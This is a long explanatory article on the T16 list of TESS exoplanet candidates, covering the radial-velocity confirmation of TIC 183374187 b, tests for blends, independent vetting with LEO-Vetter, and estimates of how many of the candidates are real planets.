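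Giant planets around M dwarfs challenge theories of planet formation. In the standard theory, a solid core grows until it is heavy enough to pull in gas. M dwarfs are small stars with low-mass discs, where cores grow slowly, and some of their giants seem to have needed more solid material than those discs contain. Glusman and colleagues counted only 20 confirmed cases within 650 light-years that met their criteria, so even a few dozen real planets among the 580 T16 candidates would be valuable. *Searching for GEMS* (2026), from the same survey, reports that these giants often have metal-rich hosts, as the standard theory would suggest.

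The same theory predicts few giants around metal-poor stars, and the evidence so far supports this. Bashi and colleagues searched 11,190 halo stars with TESS. If hot Jupiters were as common around these stars as around those NASA's Kepler telescope observed, they should have found about seven, but they found at most one.

DiTomasso and colleagues compared hot Jupiters in the thick and thin disks. Of 13 confirmed planets whose stars definitely or possibly belong to the thick disk, none had a period below 2.7 days, compared with 22% of those in the thin disk. This would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so a few dozen more planets could be enough to tell whether the difference is real. Before this work, astronomers had used chemistry to identify only two thick-disk stars with close-in giant planets, and one of them was the host of T16's confirmed planet.

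The fourth subject is the hot Neptune desert, a shortage of planets with 2 to 10 times Earth's radius and periods under about three days. *TOI-2665 b* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that intense starlight strips the atmospheres of the smaller planets and tides tear apart giants that come too close. A few planets survive there, and some may be the remains of hot Jupiters that lost much of their gas. *Demographics of Close-In TESS Exoplanets Orbiting FGK Main-sequence Stars II* (2026) found that the larger desert planets are 1.7% as common as hot Jupiters around G stars and 7.8% as common around K stars.

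Such a rare group is easy to contaminate. If blended light made 2% of the hot Jupiters around G stars look small enough to fall in the desert, more than half of the larger desert planets in the sample would actually be hot Jupiters. Eclipsing binaries would add further contamination. A few carefully checked candidates are therefore more useful for studying the desert than a long list.

### Why can't the list give planet frequencies yet?

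In comments quoted in EarthSky's *Over 10,000 new exoplanet candidates revealed!*, Roth said he was most excited about the field's shift from individual systems to "huge demographic-based surveys". Demographics requires frequencies, and a count of candidates isn't enough to calculate one:

planets per star = (candidates × share that are real) ÷ Σ (chance of alignment × chance of detection)

The sum includes every star in the search. Suppose a team searches 100,000 stars, each with a 10% chance of alignment and a 50% chance of the search detecting the planet. This is equivalent to checking 5,000 stars without missing any planets, so 20 real planets would mean a frequency of 0.4%. If the chance of detection were 25%, the same 20 planets would mean a frequency of 0.8%.

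Astronomers can use geometry to calculate the chance that a planet's orbit is aligned so that we see transits. To measure the chance of detecting those transits, they use injection-recovery tests, in which they add artificial transits to real light curves, run the search and count how many it finds. Bashi and colleagues added 20 to each of their 11,190 light curves, with random sizes and periods. Their search detected 92% of the hot Jupiters with periods under three days, and 87% also passed the automatic vetting. The rates were lower for smaller planets and longer periods.

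Roth and colleagues warn against using the known candidates that the T16 search recovered to judge how complete the list is. Earlier searches had already found those candidates, so they are easier to detect than average, and most orbit brighter stars. The team also can't use the artificial transits in the classifiers' training set to estimate how many planets CETRA misses, because it kept only the transits that CETRA had recovered.

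A full test would take more computing time than the original search, but a random sample might be enough. Glusman and colleagues made about 72 million injections into only 26,000 of their 149,316 stars. For T16, adding 20 transits to one light curve in a thousand would require about 1.7 million searches, or 2% of the original number.

The human inspection is harder to include. Bashi and colleagues vetted their signals entirely with software, arguing that manual inspection introduces biases nobody can measure. The T16 team could at least estimate the effect of inspection by mixing simulated planet signals with real ones and not telling the vetters which were which.

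## How was one of the candidates confirmed?

Roth and colleagues observed TIC 183374187 in July and September 2025, several months before they released their list. They had chosen it partly because its light curve looked promising. They measured the star's radial velocity to find the mass of the orbiting object, then checked whether a blend with other stars could explain the dips in its brightness instead.

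### An unusually old star

TIC 183374187 is about 1,200 parsecs (4,000 light-years) away. It is almost exactly as hot as the Sun, at 5,768 K, but it has 85% of the Sun's mass and is 34% wider. Stars swell slowly as they use up the hydrogen in their cores, and a star of this mass takes about 12 billion years to swell this much.

The team estimated the age from the star's temperature and density. Kepler's third law connects the density to the planet's orbit:

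star's density = (3π ÷ GP²) × (a ÷ R)³

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *P* is the period, and *a* ÷ *R* is the size of the orbit divided by the star's radius. With a period of 5.059 days and a ratio of 8.75, the star's density is 0.495 grams per cubic centimetre, about a third of the Sun's. Roth and colleagues compared this with isochrones, curves that show the properties of model stars of the same age but different masses. The star falls near the curves for 12 and 13 billion years, and their best estimate is 12.3 billion years, plus 1.3 or minus 0.6 billion. The true uncertainty is probably a little larger, because the models assume the Sun's mixture of elements and this star has a different one.

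The star's age suggests that it belongs to the Galaxy's thick disk, whose stars are more than 8 billion years old according to DiTomasso and colleagues. The T16 team also calculated the star's velocity in three dimensions from Gaia data and found it typical of the thick disk. Stars in the thin disk go round the Galaxy on nearly circular orbits close to its plane, so their velocities relative to one another are small. Thick-disk stars have more elongated and tilted orbits, and they pass through our neighbourhood faster.

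The star's position is further evidence. *TIC 183374187* (Southworth 2026), a catalogue page about the system, lists coordinates about 19 degrees from the Galaxy's south pole. The star is 1,200 parsecs away, so it lies more than 1,100 parsecs below the Galaxy's plane, while most thin-disk stars stay within a few hundred parsecs of it.

Because the two populations overlap in their motions, the team also looked at the star's chemistry. Massive stars make "alpha elements" such as magnesium, silicon and calcium, and scatter them when they explode after a few million years. Much of the Galaxy's iron built up far more slowly, from exploding white dwarfs. Stars that formed early therefore contain little iron and have a high ratio of alpha elements to iron.

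TIC 183374187 has about 40% as much iron as the Sun, relative to hydrogen. Its ratio of alpha elements to iron is about twice the Sun's, or 0.302 ± 0.106 on astronomers' logarithmic scale. DiTomasso and colleagues give values above 0.12 for the thick disk and up to about 0.2 for the thin disk, so the measurement is only one standard error from the range where the two overlap. The chemistry alone would leave some doubt, but together with the star's age, motion and position it makes a good case that the star belongs to the thick disk. Astronomers had already used chemistry to place one other host of a close-in giant planet, WASP-21, in the thick disk.

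### From a velocity to a mass

A planet and its star both orbit their common centre of mass. The star is much heavier, so it moves much more slowly, and the two momenta balance:

M × K = m × v

*M* and *m* are the masses of the star and the planet, *K* is the star's orbital speed and *v* is the planet's. For an orbit seen edge-on, *K* is also the greatest amount by which the star's radial velocity rises above or falls below its average. The planet's speed follows from the period and the star's mass:

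v = (2πGM ÷ P)^(1/3)

For this system, *v* is about 118 kilometres per second. The team measured *K* as 74 metres per second, about 1,590 times slower, so the star must be about 1,590 times as heavy as the planet. The star has 0.853 times the Sun's mass, or about 894 times Jupiter's, so the planet has 0.56 times Jupiter's mass.

Astronomers usually combine these steps into one formula, with the constants worked out in advance:

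K = 28.4 m/s × m sin i × (1 year ÷ P)^(1/3) ÷ M^(2/3)

Here *m* is in Jupiter masses, *M* is in solar masses, and *i* is the tilt of the orbit, with 90° meaning edge-on. Radial velocities alone give only *m* sin *i*, because a heavy planet on a tilted orbit can cause the same change as a lighter one seen edge-on. For a transiting planet, the shape of the transit gives the tilt. Here it is about 87°, and sin *i* is 0.998, so the correction is negligible. Rearranging the formula gives the same mass as before:

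m = (74 ÷ 28.4) × (5.059 ÷ 365.25)^(1/3) × 0.853^(2/3) = 0.56

(The conclusions of the preprint give 0.58, but its results and Southworth's catalogue both give 0.56.)

### Seven measurements

The team used the Planet Finder Spectrograph on the 6.5-metre Magellan Clay telescope in Chile. Starlight entering the instrument passes through a cell of iodine gas, which adds many fine absorption lines at known wavelengths, like the marks on a ruler. The measurement has to be very precise, because a velocity of 74 metres per second shifts a line in green light by only about 0.0001 nanometres.

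In the table below, the last column shows what a circular orbit would produce. After a transit, the planet moves away from us, so the star moves towards us and its radial velocity drops below average. If *t* is the time since the last transit, the expected velocity is:

velocity = average − K sin(2πt ÷ P)

The zero point of the measurements is arbitrary, and the team's fit puts the average at 33 metres per second.

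| Date in 2025 | Days since last transit | Measured velocity (m/s) | Expected velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | 0.4 | 14 ± 13 | −5 |
| 9 July | 4.4 | 74 ± 10 | 86 |
| 17 July | 2.3 | 0 ± 11 | 13 |
| 5 September | 1.7 | −68 ± 12 | −31 |
| 5 September | 1.7 | −20 ± 13 | −30 |
| 10 September | 1.6 | −29 ± 12 | −35 |
| 11 September | 2.6 | 72 ± 12 | 40 |

The star's velocity clearly varies, and all seven measurements fall on the expected side of the average. But the fit is rough, with measurements typically missing the expected values by about 22 metres per second, nearly twice their stated uncertainties. The oddest two, both from 5 September, differ by 48 metres per second. The team took them only 27 minutes apart, and the orbit should have changed the star's velocity by about one metre per second in that time.

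Timing may explain some of the mismatch. The TESS data are from 2018, and an uncertainty of 50 seconds in the period adds up to about seven hours over the roughly 500 orbits since then. But a timing error can't explain the two measurements from the same night. Either the stated uncertainties are too small or the star's surface adds noise.

This extra scatter helps explain the large uncertainty in the team's value for *K*, 74 ± 25 metres per second. If the stated uncertainties were the only source of error, seven measurements at these times would give *K* to within roughly 10 metres per second. The mass has the same relative uncertainty, at 0.56 ± 0.19 Jupiter masses. That is only about three standard errors from zero, and the true value could easily be 0.3 or 0.8.

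Three standard errors are more than enough to rule out a heavier object in orbit around this star, because even a very poor measurement would have revealed one. A brown dwarf with 13 times Jupiter's mass, the usual lower limit for the class, would change the star's velocity by about 1,700 metres per second in each direction. The lightest stars would change it by more than 10,000 metres per second.

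### A large and light planet

The planet's radius is 1.25 ± 0.07 times Jupiter's, and its density is 0.35 ± 0.14 grams per cubic centimetre, about half of Saturn's. Many hot Jupiters are swollen like this. The team estimates the planet's temperature at nearly 1,400 K.

The planet's true radius may be larger, because cleaning the light curve makes transits shallower. Correcting for the 5% effect implied by Hartman and colleagues' measurements would raise the estimate to 1.32 times Jupiter's radius, and using Roth and colleagues' figure of 10% would raise it to 1.39 times. The team had no light curve from another telescope to settle the question.

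### Could it be a blend?

The velocities show that no star or brown dwarf orbits TIC 183374187 every five days. They don't completely rule out a fainter eclipsing binary whose light mixes with the star's. The binary's spectral lines would move back and forth by many kilometres per second as its two stars orbit each other. If they overlap with the brighter star's lines, they can slightly distort the combined lines, which looks like a small change in the brighter star's velocity.

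*K2-399 b is not a planet* (2024) describes a blend that astronomers had accepted as a planet by statistical validation, with an estimated false-positive probability of only 0.078%. Radial velocities from three spectrographs and new transit observations then pointed to a hierarchical triple, in which two eclipsing red dwarfs orbit a brighter star.

Roth and colleagues tested for blends by fitting three models to the TESS light curve of TIC 183374187:

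- a star with a transiting planet
- a hierarchical triple
- a bright star with an unrelated eclipsing binary almost directly behind it

Every star in the models had to have a combination of mass, size, temperature and brightness consistent with the theory of how stars evolve. This makes it harder for a blend to imitate a planet, because a modeled star can't be given whatever size and brightness would produce the right dip.

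To compare the models they used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k ln(n) + χ²

The last term, χ², measures how badly the model fits. It is calculated by dividing each data point's distance from the model by its uncertainty, squaring the results, and adding them up. The first term penalizes complexity, where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *n* is the number of data points. Without this penalty, a model with more parameters would have an unfair advantage because it can fit noise. The model with the lowest BIC is preferred, and astronomers usually consider a difference of more than 10 very strong evidence.

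The BIC differences were 116.4 for the triple and 27.9 for the background binary. The preprint says the planet is very strongly favoured over both. But it gives the differences as the planet's BIC minus the blend's. Taken literally, the positive values mean that the planet has the higher BIC, which favours the blends.

The paper almost certainly prints the subtraction the wrong way round. Elsewhere, when the team compares a circular orbit with an elongated one, it correctly treats the lower BIC as better. If the printed signs were right, the triple would also be overwhelmingly more likely than the planet, the opposite of the team's conclusion. The abstract of the journal version still calls the planet confirmed.

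Assuming the signs are reversed, the case against the triple is stronger than the case against the background binary, and the gap is larger than it looks from the differences of 116.4 and 27.9. The team describes the planet and triple models as having nine adjustable parameters each, so their complexity penalties are equal and the whole 116.4 comes from the planet model's better fit. The background model has three more parameters, for the age, distance and composition of the extra star. The light curve has a little over a thousand readings, so each extra parameter adds about 7 points to the penalty. Roughly 21 of the 27.9 points would then come from the penalty, and only about 7 from a better fit.

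A difference of 7 in χ² still favours the planet, by a factor of about 30 in likelihood, but doesn't rule out a background binary on its own. The star is far from the Galaxy's plane, where background stars are few, so an eclipsing binary is unlikely to lie almost exactly behind it. Such a binary would also have to distort the star's spectrum in time with the dips, by the amount expected for a giant planet. Together, this evidence makes the planet a much better explanation, though neither the velocities nor the blend analysis would be conclusive alone.

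### Is the orbit slightly elongated?

Seven velocities are too few to determine the shape of the orbit precisely. When the team allowed the orbit to be elongated, the best-fit eccentricity was 0.23 ± 0.15, where 0 is a circle. This model had a better BIC than the circular one, but only by 2.9.

Eccentricity can't be negative, so noise tends to make a circular orbit look elongated. Roth and colleagues estimated the size of this effect, known as the Lucy-Sweeney bias:

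typical false eccentricity = √(π ÷ (4 − π)) × uncertainty

With an uncertainty of 0.15, this gives 0.29, so a circular orbit would typically appear more elongated than the one they measured. They used the circular model for the planet's listed properties and gave an upper limit of 0.51 on the eccentricity.

Tides are also a reason to expect a circular orbit. The team calculates that they would make the orbit rounder in about 550 million years, a small fraction of the star's age. This assumes a standard value for how efficiently the planet turns tidal energy into heat. If the planet were ten times less efficient, this process would take ten times as long.

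If later measurements find an elongated orbit, the planet may have reached its present position fairly recently, or another planet may be disturbing it. Either would be interesting around such an old star. DiTomasso and colleagues describe earlier studies that found that stars with hot Jupiters are younger than average, possibly because tides make many of these planets spiral into their stars. The T16 team estimates that TIC 183374187 b will do so in about 3.8 billion years.

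### What one success can show

TIC 183374187 b shows that the T16 search can find a real planet that earlier searches missed. It's a useful test because its star, at magnitude 14.1, is fainter than the usual limit of 13.5. But the star is still about six times brighter than those at the project's own limit, where signals are weaker and follow-up is harder.

Confirming one planet isn't enough to determine the false-positive rate, as Roth and colleagues acknowledge. Even if they had picked the candidate at random, one success in one attempt would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with as few as 5% of the candidates being real planets. They picked a promising candidate, so the result is even less informative about the others.

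TIC 183374187 b still appears to be the only new T16 candidate that anyone has confirmed. Southworth's catalogue page, generated in August 2026, cited only the discovery paper for the system, so nobody seems to have improved the mass measurement by then.

Lastovka and colleagues announced two validated planets in October 2026, but they don't identify either as a T16 candidate. One is in the northern sky, which TESS didn't observe in its first year. The other is in the south, but it dims its star by only 0.018%, which would be very hard to detect in a single sector. Their automatic check of T16 candidates in one field doesn't confirm or refute any of them individually.

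Their work also shows why the T16 giants need radial velocity measurements. Ten of their candidates met the numerical limits for statistical validation, but they chose not to validate seven of those because the objects were more than eight times as wide as Earth and could have been brown dwarfs or small stars.

Roth and colleagues are already following up more of their candidates, concentrating on those around metal-poor stars and other unusual hosts.

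## How many of the candidates are likely to be planets?

Nobody has measured what share of the candidates are planets. Roth and colleagues write that the false-positive rate was beyond the scope of their paper and warn that the list may contain more eclipsing binaries than usual. The only firm figure is a minimum of about 1.5%, because astronomers have confirmed 170 of the 11,554 candidates, including TIC 183374187 b.

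Three estimates together suggest that roughly 10% to 40% of the candidates are planets. The first comes from an independent check of the T16 candidates in one patch of sky, which Lastovka and colleagues published in October 2026. The second comes from forecasts of how many giant planets TESS can detect, and the third from what became of candidates from earlier searches.

### A second look at 263 candidates

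Lastovka and colleagues were looking for planets to observe with ULTRASAT, an ultraviolet space telescope due for launch in late 2027. They searched 639,736 stars in the three fields that ULTRASAT will watch most closely. One of the fields is in the southern sky, which TESS observed in its first year, and contains 263 T16 candidates.

Their search also used TESS but otherwise had little in common with T16's. They made their own light curves and looked for dips with Transit Least Squares instead of CETRA. They left out stars around which they couldn't have detected even a planet 1.5 times as wide as Jupiter on a one-day orbit. Each star had between 4 and 46 sectors of data. They searched runs of consecutive sectors together and kept a signal only if it appeared in at least a fifth of the runs, or in two of them if there were fewer than five. The signal also had to appear when they combined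 all the data.

They passed the surviving signals to LEO-Vetter, the automatic vetting program, with these results for the T16 candidates:

| Result | Number | Share of all 263 | Share of the 206 detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detected | 57 | 22% | – |
| False alarm | 89 | 34% | 43% |
| False positive | 83 | 32% | 40% |
| Nearby false positive (another star dimmed) | 11 | 4% | 5% |
| Planet candidate | 23 | 9% | 11% |

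Only one in nine of the detected signals passed, and those 23 are still candidates, not confirmed planets.

The table also shows that Lastovka and colleagues detected 78% of T16's candidates in this field, using independent light curves with several times as much data. Most of these candidates are therefore real repeating signals rather than random noise in a single sector.

Some of the 57 missing candidates may have been outside the search by Lastovka and colleagues, which left out some stars and covered only periods shorter than 12 days, while the T16 list goes up to 27 days. But a short-period planet with a signal strong enough to find in one sector should be easy to find in four or more, so any of the 57 that have short periods and orbit stars included in the second search are doubtful.

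T16's vetting clearly removed many false signals. LEO-Vetter passed 262 of the 47,823 signals that the second search flagged across its three fields, or 0.5%. It passed 11% of the signals that matched T16 candidates, about 20 times the overall rate.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from fewer false alarms, which made up 97% of the 47,823 signals but 43% of the T16 matches. Among signals that weren't false alarms, LEO-Vetter passed 19% overall and 20% of those on the T16 list. If T16's checks had been good at removing eclipsing binaries, the T16 figure should be clearly higher. The comparison is rough, because it rests on only 117 T16 candidates and the two groups differ in other ways, but it fits Roth and colleagues' own warning about binaries.

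### How LEO-Vetter sorts signals

LEO-Vetter applies a fixed set of tests, each with a numerical limit. These are some of the main ones:

| Test | A signal fails if |
|---|---|
| Shape | A transit fits the data hardly better than a straight line |
| Sine waves | The period is under 10 days and the light curve outside the dips follows a strong sine wave with a related period |
| Duration | The dip lasts over half the orbit, or about 1.7 times as long as a planet on a circular orbit would need |
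| Single events | One transit has more than 88% of the signal-to-noise of all of them combined (for ten transits or fewer) |
| Gaps | At least half of the transits fall beside gaps in the data |
| Uniqueness | Another dip or a rise elsewhere in the orbit is nearly as strong |
| Size | The object is more than 22 times as wide as Earth, or about twice as wide as Jupiter |
| Second eclipse | There is a second dip too deep to come from a hot planet passing behind its star |
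| Alternate dips | Odd and even dips differ in depth by more than three times the uncertainty |
| Position | The images place the dimming more than 15 arcseconds from the star |

The first six tests check for noise and variable stars, and the last four for binaries and blends. A T16 vetter judged much of the same evidence by eye.

One of the most effective tests checks whether all the transits are about equally strong. If *S* is the signal-to-noise ratio of all *N* transits together, *sᵢ* is the ratio for transit *i*, and *eᵢ* is the ratio it would have if every transit were equally deep, then:

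consistency = S ÷ √[χ² ÷ (N − 1)], where χ² = Σᵢ (sᵢ − eᵢ)² ÷ eᵢ

A signal fails if the result is below 7.8. For example, if five transits have a combined ratio of 20, each should have a ratio of about 8.9. If each one differs from that by 1, the result is about 53 and the signal passes easily. If one glitch supplies the whole signal and the other four supposed transits show nothing, the combined ratio is still 20, but the result is 3, so the signal fails.

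LEO-Vetter tests for noise first, so it labels a signal that fails any of those tests a false alarm, even if the signal would also have failed a test for binaries. Kunimoto and colleagues, who wrote the program, found that contact binaries, pairs of stars so close that they touch, were a main cause of the short-period signals that failed the duration test. The 89 "false alarms" on the T16 list had already repeated across several sectors, so many of them are probably binaries or pulsating stars. The split between false alarms and false positives is therefore less reliable than the total of 183 rejections.

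### Why more data makes the check stronger

If the noise is random, a dip's signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the amount of data. A dip with the T16 minimum ratio of 10 in one sector reaches about 20 in four sectors and 40 in sixteen.

This matters a lot for binaries whose two eclipses look alike. When the ratio is 10, the eclipses must differ by at least 60% of their average depth for the difference to be convincing, but when it is 20, they need to differ by only 30%. LEO-Vetter could therefore identify binaries that even the most careful person couldn't have recognised in the T16 data.

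The later images also show the shape of a dip better, because TESS saved them every ten minutes from its third year and every 200 seconds from its fifth. When Kunimoto and colleagues tested LEO-Vetter on artificial planets, it passed 70% of those in light curves with only half-hourly data and 93% of those in light curves with a mixture of old and new data. The stars in Lastovka and colleagues' search generally had such a mixture.

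### Did the check reject real planets?

Automatic tests reject some real planets. Kunimoto and colleagues added artificial planets to the light curves of M dwarfs, recovered 62,410 of them with a transit search, and ran LEO-Vetter on those, which passed 91%. It passed a similar share of real candidates, 125 of 135, after the team excluded known false positives.

The paper also gives a reliability of 97%, which is the estimated share of signals passing LEO-Vetter's noise tests that aren't noise or instrument faults. To measure it, the researchers shuffled the order of the data in real light curves, so that true planets no longer repeated on schedule, and searched for signals again. LEO-Vetter failed to label 14 of the resulting 15,655 signals as false alarms, or 0.09%. In the real search it labelled 17,895 signals as false alarms, so about 16 similar ones probably slipped through, which is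 3% of the 529 signals that passed the noise tests. The 97% isn't the share of LEO-Vetter's candidates that are planets, because some of them are binaries.

The number of planets among the 206 T16 signals depends on how many real planets LEO-Vetter rejects. This table assumes that all 23 that passed are planets:

| Share of real planets that LEO-Vetter passes | Planets among the 206 signals | Share |
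|---|---|---|
| 93% | 25 | 12% |
| 70% | 33 | 16% |
| 50% | 46 | 22% |
| 25% | 92 | 45% |

If half of the T16 signals were planets, LEO-Vetter would have to be rejecting more than three quarters of those planets. Nothing in its published tests suggests that it rejects such a large share.

However, Kunimoto and colleagues tuned the limits and ran those tests on M dwarfs brighter than magnitude 14, while most T16 candidates are giants around larger and often fainter stars. They note that the best limits depend on the data, and Lastovka and colleagues used the default limits with a new type of light curve. LEO-Vetter also did slightly worse on the strongest artificial signals, because a large planet that only grazes its star looks like a grazing binary. The 91% leaves out the position test, because the artificial planets were added only to the light curves and not to the images. On real signals,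 the position test passed all the official planets and planet candidates that had reached it.

LEO-Vetter also rejects anything more than about twice as wide as Jupiter, while the T16 team kept objects up to about 2.4 times as wide. Planets in that range are so rare that the stricter limit excludes few of them. But it could exclude an ordinary hot Jupiter if the catalogue overestimates the size of its star, because the planet's calculated size is proportional to the star's.

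LEO-Vetter may have rejected some real planets, which is a reason for caution. The three fields that Lastovka and colleagues searched already contained 77 confirmed transiting planets and 219 candidates. Of the 262 candidates they found, 181 were new, so they apparently recovered only 81 of the 296 known planets and candidates, or 27%. LEO-Vetter almost certainly didn't cause that entire loss, because many of the known planets must be too small, or have periods too long, for a search limited to 12 days and partly split into short runs of data. If it had, the planets among the 206 T16 signals could number about 84, or 41%. Counting the known planets that the search detected but LEO-Vetter rejected would show how strict the check was.

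### Is the field typical?

The southern field is centred about 13 degrees from the southern ecliptic pole, where TESS's sectors overlap, so many of its stars had several light curves from the first year alone. The T16 team searched each light curve separately and required a signal in only one, so noise was more likely to produce a candidate around a star with several light curves.

The number of candidates fits this explanation. The field covers about 1.2% of the sky that TESS observed in its first year but has 2.3% of the T16 candidates, even though it lies well away from the star-rich plane of the Galaxy. Some of the extra candidates may be real planets, because those also had several chances to be found. But false alarms are probably more common in this field than in a typical one.

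Blends, however, are probably more common outside this field. Many of the T16 stars lie near the Galaxy's plane, so the average one has more close neighbours than a star in this field. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Some of the 23 candidates that passed were probably known before T16. About 9% of all T16 candidates were already known, which would be 24 in this field if they were spread evenly. The pass rate for new candidates may therefore be lower than the overall 11%.

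### How many planets should the search have found?

The second approach uses the total number of candidates instead of assessing each one. If TESS could have detected only a few thousand giant planets in its first year, most of the roughly 10,890 giant candidates must be something else.

Forecasts for bright stars are the most reliable. In *Predicting the Exoplanet Yield of the TESS Prime and Extended Missions*, Kunimoto, Winn and colleagues (2022) simulated planets around 9.4 million real stars, using noise levels measured from TESS data. They predicted that the first year of data would reveal 1,753 ± 178 planets more than eight times as wide as Earth. The simulation included no giant planets around faint, cool stars, and nearly all the other stars were brighter than magnitude 13.

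The T16 list has 3,338 candidates brighter than magnitude 13.5. Extending the estimate half a magnitude fainter, to that limit, might add half as many planets again, for a total of about 2,600. The T16 search kept about two thirds of the confirmed planets whose signals were strong enough, so it should list around 1,750 of those 2,600. This suggests that no more than about half of even the brighter candidates are planets.

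The Faint Star Search, an earlier search of similar stars, found far fewer candidates. Kunimoto and colleagues listed 1,014 hot Jupiter candidates from two years of images and cautioned that some would be false positives. The forecast for two years, covering both brighter and fainter stars, is about 3,100 giant planets. The earlier search probably missed many real planets, and T16 probably found some of those along with many binaries.

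*A Revised Exoplanet Yield from the Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS)* (Barclay, Pepper and Quintana, 2018) uses a simpler calculation for fainter stars. It estimates that TESS could detect a Jupiter-sized planet around a Sun-like star as faint as magnitude 14.7, and counts 20.2 million dwarf stars (ordinary stars like the Sun, as opposed to giants) between roughly magnitude 12 and that limit. In the paper's simulation of brighter stars, TESS detected a planet more than four times as wide as Earth around 0.069% of them. Applying that rate to the fainter stars gave 14,000 more planets. Requiring at least three transits and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 lowered the rate to 0.050% and the total to 10,000.

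Those totals are for the whole sky. TESS observed a little over two fifths of it in the first year, which reduces the totals to between 4,300 and 6,000. These estimates are also optimistic, because Barclay and colleagues assumed that planets are as easy to detect around the fainter stars as around the brighter ones.

The oldest forecast is the most optimistic. ExoPAG's *Resources Needed for Planetary Confirmation and Characterization* (2018), a report by a NASA advisory group, cites 2015 simulations that predicted about 50,000 candidates in two years of full-frame images, including 20,000 planets. The simulations covered planets of all sizes around about 150 million stars. The share of real planets was an assumption based on the brighter stars that TESS recorded every two minutes, where about 35% of signals should be real.

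### An estimate for the T16 stars

It is also possible to start from the 56.4 million stars in the T16 search and work out how many transiting hot Jupiters the list should contain:

planets on the list = stars × share that are suitable × planets per star × chance of alignment × share found and kept

Giant stars are unsuitable because a planet blocks too little of their light. Barclay and colleagues' count implies about 10 million suitable dwarfs in the first-year sky down to magnitude 14.7, including the bright ones, or 18% of the T16 stars. Lastovka and colleagues' selection, which went down to magnitude 16, left about 1,050 suitable stars per square degree. The same density across the whole first-year sky would give about 18 million, or 32%. Their fields are far from the Galaxy's plane, so the true number could be higher. The last column of the table below assumes that half of the T16 stars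 are suitable.

Cui and colleagues' survey of Sun-like stars found 0.39 hot Jupiters per 100 stars. The chance of alignment is about 10%.

The last factor, two thirds, is the least certain. The T16 search kept that share of the confirmed planets whose signals were strong enough to pass the first cut, so two thirds is a reasonable maximum. If half of the hot Jupiters had signals too weak to pass that cut, the factor would fall to one third.

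| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable stars | 10 million | 18 million | 28 million |
| Hot Jupiters per star | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| Chance of alignment | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Transiting hot Jupiters | 3,900 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| Share found and kept | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Hot Jupiters on the list | 1,300 | 3,500 | 7,300 |
| Share of the 10,890 giant candidates | 12% | 32% | 67% |

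The high column is unrealistic because it combines the largest number of stars with the best chance of detection. The additional stars are mostly the faintest, and a typical hot Jupiter's dip falls below T16's noise limit at about magnitude 15. Even if the search had found and kept every transiting hot Jupiter around 18 million stars, about a third of the giant candidates would be something else.

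The estimates in the low column may be too low, however. The T16 list also includes giants with periods longer than ten days and planets down to half of Jupiter's width, some of which don't count as hot Jupiters. The forecasts include more of these planets and give higher rates. Barclay and colleagues' two rates would give 5,000 to 6,900 detectable planets for 10 million stars. If the T16 search kept two thirds of them, it would list 3,300 to 4,600, or 31% to 42% of its giant candidates.

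### What happened to earlier candidates?

Astronomers have counted the planets and false positives among earlier TESS candidates, but in easier samples. Kunimoto, Winn and colleagues looked at official candidates more than eight times as wide as Earth around F stars, which are slightly hotter than the Sun. Astronomers had confirmed 69 as planets and identified 53 as false positives, so 43% of the settled cases were false positives. The team found lower false-positive rates for G, K and M stars.

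Those candidates' stars are mostly brighter than the stars in the T16 list, and groups of trained people had vetted the candidates. Some of the 69 were also planets already known before TESS observed them, which lowers the false-positive rate. A new list with fainter stars and less thorough vetting should do worse than 43%.

A much lower figure comes from Planet Patrol, a NASA project in which volunteers check TESS candidates. In NASA's *Planet Patrollers Turn In 144 Imposter Planets*, the astronomer Luca Cacciapuoti says that the team expects five false positives for every true planet candidate in the full-frame images. If so, 17% of the signals would be planets. In the project's actual results, volunteers checked 999 candidates and found 144 of them, or 14%, to be false, but passing that check didn't confirm the other 855 as planets.

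The ratio of five false positives to one planet matches a calculation by Barclay and colleagues. The 2015 simulations had predicted one false positive for every 180 stars. Barclay and colleagues expected a detectable planet around about one in 170 of the stars that TESS recorded every two minutes, so planets and false positives would be about equally common among them. For other stars on the mission's target list, they expected only one detectable planet per 1,000 stars. With binaries just as common, there would be more than five false positives for each planet. For the faint stars down to magnitude 14.7, with one planet per 2,000 stars, the ratio rises to 11.

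These ratios describe signals before vetting, so they are too pessimistic for the T16 list. Among official candidates with a settled status, the T16 search kept 66% of the planets and 31% of the false positives. If it kept the same proportions of unvetted signals, a starting ratio of 5.6 false positives per planet would produce a list with 28% planets, and a ratio of 11 would produce one with 16%. The real percentage could be higher, because the official false positives had already passed one round of vetting and were harder to recognise than average. It could also be lower, because faint stars provide less evidence.

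### A reasonable range

The check in the southern field suggests that 10% to 20% of the candidates are planets, after allowing for some real planets that LEO-Vetter rejected. The expected number of giant planets is consistent with a higher share, up to about 40%. Together, these estimates give a range of 10% to 40%, or 1,200 to 4,600 planets.

The share of candidates that are planets is unlikely to be much above 40%. For that, LEO-Vetter would have to reject about three quarters of real hot Jupiters, but its own tests suggest that it rejects about a tenth of planets in general. TESS would also have to detect more giants around faint stars than most forecasts predict. If the share were much below 10%, the search would have missed most of the planets it should have found, yet it kept two thirds of the confirmed planets with strong signals.

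The best estimate is probably that about 20% of the candidates, or 2,300, are planets. It relies on the southern field, the only place where anyone has tested the T16 candidates themselves with better data. The share should be lower among the new candidates. Of the known candidates whose status astronomers have settled, 69% are planets. If that rate holds for all 1,052 known candidates, they include about 700 of the 2,300 planets. That leaves about 1,600 planets among the 10,502 new candidates, or 15%, far below the 61% needed to double the official count of exoplanets.

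Even 1,600 new planets would equal about a quarter of the number confirmed by October 2026. The chance of being a planet varies greatly among the candidates. It should be highest for those with strong, flat-bottomed dips around brighter stars with few neighbours, and lowest for those around stars near magnitude 16.

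## What would it take to confirm the rest?

If about 15% of the new candidates are planets, the list contains roughly 1,600 undiscovered planets and almost 9,000 other signals. Telling them apart takes telescope time, and most of the stars are faint. Roth and colleagues estimated how much time, based on the spectrograph they had used to confirm TIC 183374187 b.

### How long does it take to weigh a planet?

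The exposure time depends on how much the star's velocity changes and how much light reaches the telescope. Take a planet with Jupiter's mass on a 10-day orbit around a star like the Sun. The velocity rises and falls by:

K = 28.4 m/s × (365.25 ÷ 10)^(1/3) = 94 m/s

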